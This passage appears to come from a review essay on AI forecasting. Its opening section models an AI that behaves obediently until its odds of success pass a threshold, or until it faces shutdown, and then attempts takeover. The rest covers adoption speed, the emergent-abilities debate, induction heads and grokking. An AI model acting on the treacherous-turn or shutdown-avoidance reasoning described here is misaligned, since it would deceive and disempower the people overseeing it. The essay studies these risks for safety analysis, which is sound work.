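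p > p* = (V_comply − V_fail)/(V_win − V_fail)

With V_comply = 0.3, V_fail = 0 and V_win = 1, the threshold p* is 0.3. Suppose p, the AI's chance of success, follows the success curve from the first section, where the index rises by 1.25 points a month. Then p is 18% in month 9, 27% in month 10 and 38% in month 11. Through month 10 the AI makes no attempt, so its record looks just like that of an AI that never would, and an observer extrapolating from that record would predict no misconduct. By month 11 an attempt is worth more to it than obedience, so its behaviour goes from full obedience to attempted takeover, even though its ability has grown no faster than in any other month.

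The formula assumes that the AI has fairly stable aims, estimates p reasonably well and must either act now or never act. If it can wait, an AI that expects to get stronger has reason to do so even when p is above p*. If it expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has different aims, waiting is worth less, and it may act early despite poor odds.

Bostrom describes other versions in which the AI doesn't simply wait to strike. It might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who shut it down trust its successor too much. Or it might sincerely try to make its sponsor happy, at first by being helpful and making money, until it becomes clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. This second AI could behave well in early tests without hiding anything, because it hadn't yet found a better way to reach its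 goal. A search for concealed intentions would have found none.

### What moves the decision threshold

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* also treats an attempted takeover as a rational choice, which requires that the AI see a realistic chance of success. A commenter on the essay replies that takeover could be possible and even easy without being rational, because the AI might lose more than it gains. The commenter's own values differ at least slightly from almost everyone else's, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered the commenter. People with different aims mostly trade and obey laws because they benefit from it. In the formula, this means that V_comply is high, or that fighting leaves even the winner worse off.

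The risk of being shut down, by contrast, lowers p*. Suppose an AI gains one unit of value in each period it runs and discounts the future by 1% per period. Continuing to run is worth 100 units if there is no risk of shutdown, but only about 50 if the risk is 1% per period. If a successful takeover would remove that risk and restore the full 100 units, while a failed one would leave the AI with nothing, p* is about 0.5. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold from the discount factor, the chance of shutdown and the cost of confrontation, and finds that an AI with roughly these figures has a strong incentive to remove the threat. An AI whose objectives penalise harming people has no such incentive.

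Developers might raise the threshold by offering the AI something for its cooperation. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* considers how a credible deal could discourage defiance, partly because an AI that cares about honesty and keeping promises would be more reluctant to break an agreement. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AIs to be risk-averse, since humans could often offer such AIs enough to keep them from rebelling. Suppose humans offer an AI 9% of the resources it could seize. If its utility is proportional to resources, p* is 0.09, but if its utility is the square root of resources, p* rises to 0.3 because the offer gives it 30% of the utility of a complete victory.

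In this model, though, a higher p* only delays the attempt if the AI would still prefer victory and keeps getting stronger. Raising p* from 0.3 to 0.9 in the worked example postpones the attempt by about six months, but also raises its chance of success from 30% to 90%. The delay is valuable if people use it to improve their defences or the AI's aims. Otherwise, it replaces an attempt that would probably fail with one that would probably succeed.

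### Early attempts that fail

An AI that acts when it has a 30% chance of success will fail 70% of the time. This suggests a serious objection to the treacherous turn argument. If there were many AI systems with different abilities and aims, some would act too soon, and their failures would warn everyone else.

Suppose 100 equally capable AI systems are improving at the same rate, and each attempts a takeover once, when its chance of success reaches a certain threshold. The thresholds are 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%. The probability that the first eleven attempts all fail is then about 50%, so people would probably see several failed takeovers before a successful one, even if they did nothing in response to the failures. But if the 100 systems are copies of one model with a threshold of 90%, and they act together, there is only a 10% chance of any warning from a failed attempt.

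The number of AI systems therefore matters less than the variety of their aims and judgement. Kokotajlo lists this variety, along with small failures that people can learn from, among the things that matter about takeoff speed. A leading developer today may run a vast number of copies of a single model, and their thresholds for acting would be much more alike than those of the same number of people. The copies may still get different instructions and information, and some may misjudge their chances. An overconfident AI would act before it is ready, and people could learn from its failure.

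Kokotajlo doubts that people can count on rivalry between AIs for protection, even though each system would have reason to expose or resist the others. European empires conquered much of the world while fighting one another, and AIs with very different aims might still agree that people who want stronger safeguards are in the way.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to appear in ordinary use, long before any system controls something important. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An organisation gives a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less. This process should catch systems that take instructions too literally, but it is much weaker against the AI in Bostrom's story, which passes each test because passing brings it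 more responsibility.

Some researchers regard deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it as well as making it possible. Developers can also examine a model's internals, which no one can do with a human suspect. If these methods can reveal a model's aims while it is still behaving well, a later turn against its developers need not come as a surprise. If they reveal only its behavior, developers may remove the systems that rebel too early and keep those that wait to rebel.

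Even an obvious failure is a useful warning only if people have time to act on it. *takes on takeoff* points out that a jump may leave little time between a warning and catastrophe, or that there may be no warning.

### Why economic growth may be a late warning

Kokotajlo's essay challenges Christiano's proposal to use growth in world output as a warning sign. Kokotajlo is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which could come well before anyone notices that an AI has taken over. He observes that the AI abilities that would speed up the economy are different from those that would bring about the point of no return, and each set would take effect after its own delay, so the economic effect may not come first.

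For instance, suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in year 1 but takes five years to spread, while AI that could escape human control arrives in year 3 and needs one year to escape. Humans lose control in year 4, and economic output takes off in year 6. The economically useful AI arrives first, as Christiano would expect, but the growth it causes comes too late to serve as a warning.

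Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the economic delay might be longer. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established companies. It also requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, whereas one system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. And an AI may not need to defeat a government if its main obstacle is a small group of researchers who say that its safety training failed. It would then only have to help persuade the authorities that the training worked, which many respected people may already believe.

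His historical example, which he calls far from perfect, is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet on the long-run data he uses, world output was still following its ancient trend, and growth did not accelerate much until around 1850. One commenter replied that country-level figures are more reliable and that growth was already unusual by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure, but thought that most of his argument still held.

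Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not convinced and still expects growth to speed up first, because AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. In his view, a company could deploy a product and profit from it in the months or years before a substantially better version exists. Both agree that AI could eventually transform the economy, but they disagree about how long the delays will be. A slow rise in output is therefore weak evidence that the danger is still far off.

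### Slow adoption and the routes around it

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed argument that AI's effects will be gradual whatever happens to its abilities. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products, and find a limit on speed at each stage. One limit comes from the consequences of mistakes. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of improvement because they learn on real roads, where errors can kill.

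Adoption is slow even when a product is available to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their position that crossing a capability threshold is necessary for a transformative effect but not always sufficient, because many of the limits on an AI's power are external and it can't remove them by improving its own design.

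AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the prediction of slow adoption and the proposed speed limits. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside organisations. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, asks whether more capable systems might instead transfer what they have learned from fields where data is easy to collect. If they can, they will need less time in the workplace to learn each new use, and adoption could speed up sharply. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that effects that are gradual at first need not stay gradual.

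For takeover, it matters even more whether the dangerous route depends on adoption. Someone has to choose to put an AI in charge of a bank or a power grid, so slow, cautious institutions offer real protection there. But an AI with access to a computer and a connection could break into a network without its victims choosing to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that it would face the same defences that stop human attackers. That is reasonable, but the protection then depends on strong defences rather than slow adoption. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where one government can order a system into use and rivalry gives it a reason to hurry.

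*AGI is not a milestone* also concedes that it could be wrong about AI that improves itself, which might have some sudden effects even if widespread adoption stayed slow. It calls for early warning systems to detect self-improvement. If the paper is right about adoption but wrong about self-improvement, economic output would give people very little warning, because the economy would still be absorbing older models while the most capable ones were already beyond control.

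## Whether jumps in test scores come from the way answers are scored

The argument about sudden consequences assumed that the abilities behind them grow gradually. By 2022, researchers who tested language models had collected dozens of cases that seemed to show abilities appearing suddenly. Small and medium-sized models did no better than guessing at a task that a larger model could do. In 2023 a team at Stanford argued that many of these jumps come from strict marking, which gives an almost correct answer the same zero as nonsense. If they are right, more forgiving scoring could reveal some abilities while they are still developing.

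### Abilities that appeared with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Scores stay near random guessing up to some model size, then rise well above it. Many of the paper's examples use few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved problems and then attempts a new one without further training. The paper measures scale mainly by training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

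| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, writing out the working | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Mathematical word problems, reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
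| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The compute in the last row is about 28,000 times that in the first, so abilities do not all appear at the same scale. Some techniques also helped only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat direct answers only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. One method of training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

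Flat scores are easy to misread, as happened with the Word in Context test. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the one-shot version, and its developers suspected that the network's basic design or its training objective was the cause. They suggested building a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and roughly eight times the compute.

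The model size at which an ability appears can also vary. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest that better training data may be one reason. One group found that instruction training needed a model with 68 billion parameters, but another later got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A dangerous ability that first appears in a very large model could therefore appear in a much smaller one soon afterwards.

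Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection to their work, warning that exact-match scoring of long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer as well as the usual score, and found that the loss improved even among small models that scored close to chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there are no long answers to get partly right. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which the score would start to rise.

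### How steady improvement becomes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this warning into a mathematical model. Suppose that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly as a model gets larger:

loss = (N/c)^α

N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, that probability is

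p = exp(−loss)

and it rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the test gives credit only if all of them are right, and that the model gets each one right or wrong independently of the others. The chance of credit is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy = p^L

A more forgiving test might count the wrong tokens instead. The average number is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a ten-token answer, the two tests give very different impressions of the same models.

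| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Accuracy rises 11 points between the first row and the second, where the model's errors fall from five to two, but 49 points between the second and the fourth, where errors fall by only another one and a half. If each tenfold increase in model size cut the loss on these tokens to a third (an invented rate), four models, each ten times the size of the last, would score 0.1%, 10%, 46% and 77%, even though the loss followed a perfect power law.

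The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, though they found that the formula still reproduced the general shape of the published jumps. The formula can be badly wrong when questions differ in difficulty, so an average p alone is not enough to predict a score. Suppose a model gets every token right on half of the questions and 60% of tokens right on the other half. Its average p is 0.8, so the formula predicts 11% accuracy, but the model would get about 50% of the answers right.

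### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the team marked each answer as right or wrong, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers showed the familiar jump. Then they marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved steadily with size.

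The models also answered many more questions. A model with an accuracy of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it looks completely incapable. On the larger tests, every model did better than chance even under strict marking, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. With only four model sizes, the tests could still miss a bend in the curve between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. But the evidence is convincing that the small models could do a little of the arithmetic, an ability that smaller tests would have scored as zero.

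The second test was a survey of published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BIG-Bench's creators proposed two measures of how scores change with model size, "linearity" and "breakthroughness". Schaeffer and colleagues took a similar measure from the BIG-Bench paper. It divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared step). Scores of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 50% give a value of 49, while 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% give 4.

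By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps for any task and model family. The team also used a list of jumps that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92% of these appeared under either exact string match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, or multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. The 92% figure is weaker evidence that these metrics cause jumps if many of the tests used them, since a common metric would account for many jumps even if it caused none.

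Schaeffer and colleagues found more direct evidence by looking up the Brier scores for several tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer. The team also pointed out that about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make 88,000 combinations, so some jumps might appear by chance.

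For the third test, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They chose computer vision because they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities there. In one experiment, they trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, larger networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. In another experiment, a network received credit only if it identified every handwritten character in a set, and scores again jumped as the networks grew.

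*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general form of this effect. If Z is a model's underlying score on a question and τ is the pass mark, the test measures the probability that Z exceeds τ. If Z follows a bell curve across questions and its average rises steadily, the pass rate very nearly follows the success curve from the first section.

### What the Stanford team did and didn't claim

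The argument was stated more strongly in public than in the paper. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Rylan Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". According to an explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the science committee of the US House of Representatives went further and wrote that rigorous statistics had "debunked" the paper by Wei and colleagues.

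Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the emergent abilities reported in language models appear to be products of how researchers analysed the results. They accept that other abilities may really appear abruptly. They also accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that people's judgements of quality might have thresholds. They couldn't test several of the models in question, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, because the developers kept them private.

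Given these limits, Schaeffer's prediction about AGI does not follow from the paper. The paper shows that people could have foreseen some past jumps if they had chosen other metrics, but it doesn't show that they will choose the right metrics for the next jump.

### Wei's reply

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under other metrics but argued that they still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. CSET agrees that all-or-nothing metrics are often more important in practice, and notes that the Stanford team didn't dispute this.

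Wei also argued that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict when the exact score will rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. His own team had measured smoothly improving losses and still couldn't predict the jumps. CSET adds that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. The work on observational scaling laws described in the first section has since provided some of that evidence. Its method often predicted the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance. Detecting such small differences requires large tests, as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued, and the method doesn't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test.

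Wei also gave counterexamples. On a BIG-Bench task that involves converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself has a large kink that would have been hard to predict, and several metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. On some other tasks, scores fall through several model sizes and then jump. The formula p^L can't produce this pattern from steady progress, because p^L always rises when p rises. When scores fall, either p has fallen or something outside the formula is affecting the result.

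Wei had less success with the objection that jumps come from testing too few model sizes. Critics had argued that one extra parameter surely wouldn't take a model from 50% to 90%, so the curve must be smooth if enough sizes are tested. Wei conceded that this might be true, but replied that one still couldn't predict the rise from the flat part of the curve. He wrote that developers can predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but can't predict other behaviour even from models with half the compute. This is a good defence of the claim that jumps are unpredictable, but in making it Wei gives up the claim that there is a true break in the curve.

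### A threshold in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer performed about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

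On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and the GSM8K math problems in both languages. On MMLU, where each question has four options, accuracy stayed around 25% at every loss above 2.2.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two examinations using continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right option also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, for which lower is better, started to improve earlier, but they argue that this meant very little. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although neither can tell a right answer from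 a wrong one. Only scores below 0.75 show any knowledge of the subject.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Brier scores that the Stanford team reported for LaMDA. They estimate that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks shown. If so, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less overconfident. This estimate is less certain than the results of their own experiments because they had to guess how the published scores were scaled. If the estimate is right, it weakens the Stanford team's best evidence about multiple-choice tests, but not the team's results on arithmetic.

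Du and colleagues left an important gap by trying continuous metrics only on the two examinations and not on the mathematics problems, where answers must match exactly and the p^L explanation is most plausible. They also found the loss value of 2.2 after training the models, and it applies only to their text and tokenizer. Scores in their curves rise gradually from chance rather than leaping, but this bend would still count as a discontinuity under the strict definition in the first section, which includes a step in the rate of change. Someone watching only the loss would have seen nothing unusual at 2.2.

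### Probability on the wrong answers

The next Stanford paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), complicated the original argument. It studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced, for each question, the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

A model first assigns a probability to the right answer among everything it might write next. The scoring process then removes everything that isn't one of the options and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Finally, the model gets a mark if the right option has the highest probability. The researchers measured how closely the result for each question followed training compute at each stage. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90%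 of questions at the first stage but for only about 40% after the rescaling, and the final marks followed compute less closely still.

The mark also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 40% and each wrong option 20%, it earns the mark. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option, it fails. A larger model can even score lower while giving the right option a higher probability. Suppose a small model gives the right option 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest of the probability on text that isn't an option. If a larger model gives them 10% and 12%, the mark falls from 1 to 0 even though the probability of the right option has risen fivefold.

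"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" (2024) found that the probabilities a model gives to the right and wrong options on a multiple-choice question usually both rise with compute. But for the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and these differences don't cancel out when a test averages over many questions. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a continuous metric, hardly made scores more predictable, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. This significantly qualifies the suggestion in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. The 2024 paper suggested that forecasters might do better by fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question,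 but it didn't establish whether such trends would hold for larger models.

The two sides have moved closer together on this point. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models assigned higher probability to right and wrong options alike during training, and began to distinguish between them only near the end. A model may first learn what an answer to a chemistry question looks like and only later learn which answer is correct. The loss on the right answer falls during both periods, but the score rises only in the second. So a measure can improve smoothly and still be of little use for predicting the score.

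### Where the dispute stands

Recent surveys still treat the question as open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces emergent abilities and says that researchers have disputed whether they appear suddenly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the exchange between the Stanford team and Du and colleagues, and describes a different sceptical explanation, that many apparent abilities result from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the examples in its prompt. This explanation may change what researchers should say the model has learned, but it does little to reduce concern about misuse, because an attacker can also put examples in a prompt.

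Other researchers have looked for changes that no scoring rule could produce. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, which it interprets as a sign of real reorganisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for detecting such transitions and tracing them to particular parts of a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that before claiming a jump, researchers try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, and look for internal signs that change before the score does.

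It is still unclear how many of the reported jumps come from scoring. The closest figure, from 2023, is that 92% of them occurred under two strict metrics, but this doesn't show how many disappeared after rescoring. Scoring explains the jumps well for arithmetic with long answers. It is a doubtful explanation for multiple-choice exams, and it fails where the loss itself has a kink, unless that kink is noise.

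### Harms that earn no partial credit

Even where the Stanford explanation is right and a jump comes from the way answers are scored, some harms can jump in the same way. Suppose that breaking into a network takes ten correct commands in a row and that one mistake ends the attempt. As a model's chance of getting each command right rises from 0.8 to 0.95, its chance of breaking in rises from 11% to 60%. A researcher who counted correct commands could draw a nearly straight line, but the harm would be no more gradual, because the network's owner loses nothing until all ten are right. Errors compound in the same way over long tasks.

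For some harms, damage should grow roughly in line with skill. A slightly more convincing fraudulent email, for example, will probably deceive slightly more people. The argument that jumps in test scores come from strict scoring is reassuring here, because if the underlying skill improves smoothly, that smooth curve is a better guide to the damage than the jump.

Many retries can let a model cause harm before its test scores jump. At an accuracy of 0.1%, a model that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That may be enough if the model can recognise success and failed attempts have no consequences, as when it tests an attack on its own copy of a program. Yet the same model would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions with one attempt each. Because such a low success rate can be dangerous, using larger tests matters more for safety than choosing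 between strict and forgiving marking.

Smooth metrics could still provide early warning if researchers choose them in advance. In the ten-command example, someone tracking individual commands would see the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 while complete break-ins were still uncommon, but they would need to know which commands are correct. CSET gives the harder example of a RAND experiment in which teams, some with access to a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks. It is far from obvious which smooth measure would predict how large a model must be before such help becomes significant. Researchers can calculate the probability a model gives each digit of a sum because they know the answer, but they have no answer to compare with for an attack that nobody has carried out. A model that rarely reproduces a known attack might also still find a different one.

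## Whether smooth loss conceals abrupt learning of single skills

A more forgiving marking scheme can make a jump in test scores disappear, but that doesn't show that networks learn everything gradually. Training loss is an average, so it can fall smoothly even if each of its components drops in a single step, at different times. Researchers have therefore studied single tasks, single tokens and single parts of a network. In small models they have found real steps, though much of the learning was gradual.

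### How many small steps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a short procedure such as continuing a numbered list, or some other basic skill, and at any moment the network either has it or lacks it. The model assumes that networks learn the most useful skills first. If every skill saves the same amount of loss whenever it applies, the most useful skills are the ones that text calls for most often. Finally, the model assumes that these frequencies follow a power law, so that the share of tokens needing the k-th skill is

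p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Suppose that the loss on a token is b nats before the network has the skill it needs and a nats afterwards. When the network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] · n^(−α)

The loss above the floor a therefore falls roughly as n^(−α), the same form as the scaling laws in the first section. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, and the loss follows the same power law in parameters. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for data is smaller, α/(α+1), because each new skill is rarer than the last and takes more text to learn.

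The table uses α = 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured in the Pythia models, and an invented saving of 5 nats per token.

| Skills learned | Tokens per million that need the latest skill | Drop in average loss from the latest skill (nats) | Loss still above the floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79,000 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 6,500 | 0.03 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 540 | 0.003 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.0002 | 2.7 |
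| 10,000 | 4 | 0.00002 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.0000015 | 1.8 |

Every skill in the table is learned all at once, but after the first few, the individual drops in loss are too small to see. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned removes about 17% of the remaining loss.

If a skill matters for one token in a million and lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats, learning it lowers average loss by 0.000005 nats. Doubling both parameters and training tokens lowers the loss by about 0.03 nats, or 6,000 times as much, according to the Chinchilla formula in the first section. Nobody could tell from the loss curve when the model learned that one skill, even if it was the skill that made a dangerous plan work.

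The model shows that smooth loss is compatible with abrupt learning, but a smooth loss curve is not evidence for the model, since purely gradual learning would also produce one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper compares it with a "Domino model", in which the time needed to reach the n-th skill can grow merely in proportion to n, but doesn't claim that this alternative fully describes scaling either.

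### From an artificial task to real text

To check that the mechanism can work in a real network, Michaud and colleagues built a task out of 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of ones and zeros. The first 500 digits identified the subtask, and the answer was whether the sum of three of the remaining 100 digits was odd or even. Each subtask used a different set of three digits, and the frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law.

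This is a proof of concept on data designed to fit the theory, and real text is messier. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a prediction "monogenic" if it depends on one skill and "polygenic" if it draws on many and improves a little with each.

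The researchers also tried to identify individual skills. Using the smallest Pythia model, they grouped 10,000 tokens by the changes to the network's parameters that would most improve each prediction. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty in their estimate at 0.2 or more, so the match is only weak evidence for the theory.

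Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was that everything a network learns is discrete, and that it might be simpler to treat all learning as smooth. Even the sharp drops in loss on single tokens could be noise, because the team trained only one model of each size. Testing this requires either following one skill closely through training or repeating the training many times, and other researchers have since done both.

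### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known abrupt change in a language model's training. A transformer contains attention heads, small components that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head uses these records to find a previous occurrence of the current token, then makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If "Durs" was followed by "ley" earlier on the page, the model will give "ley" a higher probability after the next "Durs". This works for any sequence, including random tokens that the model has never seen together.

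Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats until the models had been trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for the large models was perhaps 1–2% of the run.

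The change did show in the training loss as a small bump, the only part of training where the curve became steeper instead of continuing to flatten. Not every prediction improved. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing repetitions of "Dursley" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" earlier in the passage.

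Repetition is common in text, so a skill for handling it affects a large share of tokens, which most skills do not. Olsson and colleagues remark that many behaviours of interest, such as the emergence of arithmetic, would be "microscopic on the loss curve". If learning such a widely used skill makes only a small bump, an observer can infer very little about rarer skills from a flat stretch of the curve.

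There is good evidence that induction heads cause small models to get better at learning from context. One-layer transformers normally can't form these heads, and they had no bump in their loss curves and learned little from context. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form the heads, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from as few as 15 snapshots of a training run.

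*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar step in a small transformer trained to label an item using two labelled examples. The model first learned to pick one of the two labels at random. Its loss then suddenly fell almost to zero as the induction circuit formed, and its accuracy reached 99.99%.

A network can change sharply without each of its parts changing sharply, though. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the abrupt improvement. A smooth curve can therefore hide a step that is itself made up of smooth changes, so whether learning looks abrupt depends on the level at which an observer measures it.

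### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described a delay in learning that they called grokking. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. As Barez and colleagues recount, the networks soon got the training problems right but did little better than chance on problems they hadn't seen. After much more training, their accuracy on new problems rose sharply. Training loss did not signal the rise, because it had been low since early in the run.

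In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined how such networks worked internally. They found that the trained network added numbers using an algorithm based on trigonometric identities, and they devised measures of how much of that algorithm was in place at each point in training. The algorithm had developed gradually throughout the long plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. The score jumped when the algorithm became dominant and training removed what remained of the memorisation.

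A later explanation treats grokking as a competition between memorising and a general method. Training that penalises large parameters favours whichever method gets the same results with smaller ones, which is the general method when there are enough problems. Barez and colleagues report that this explanation correctly predicted two further effects, including "ungrokking", where a network goes back to memorising. Researchers can also cause or prevent grokking by changing the initial size of the parameters.

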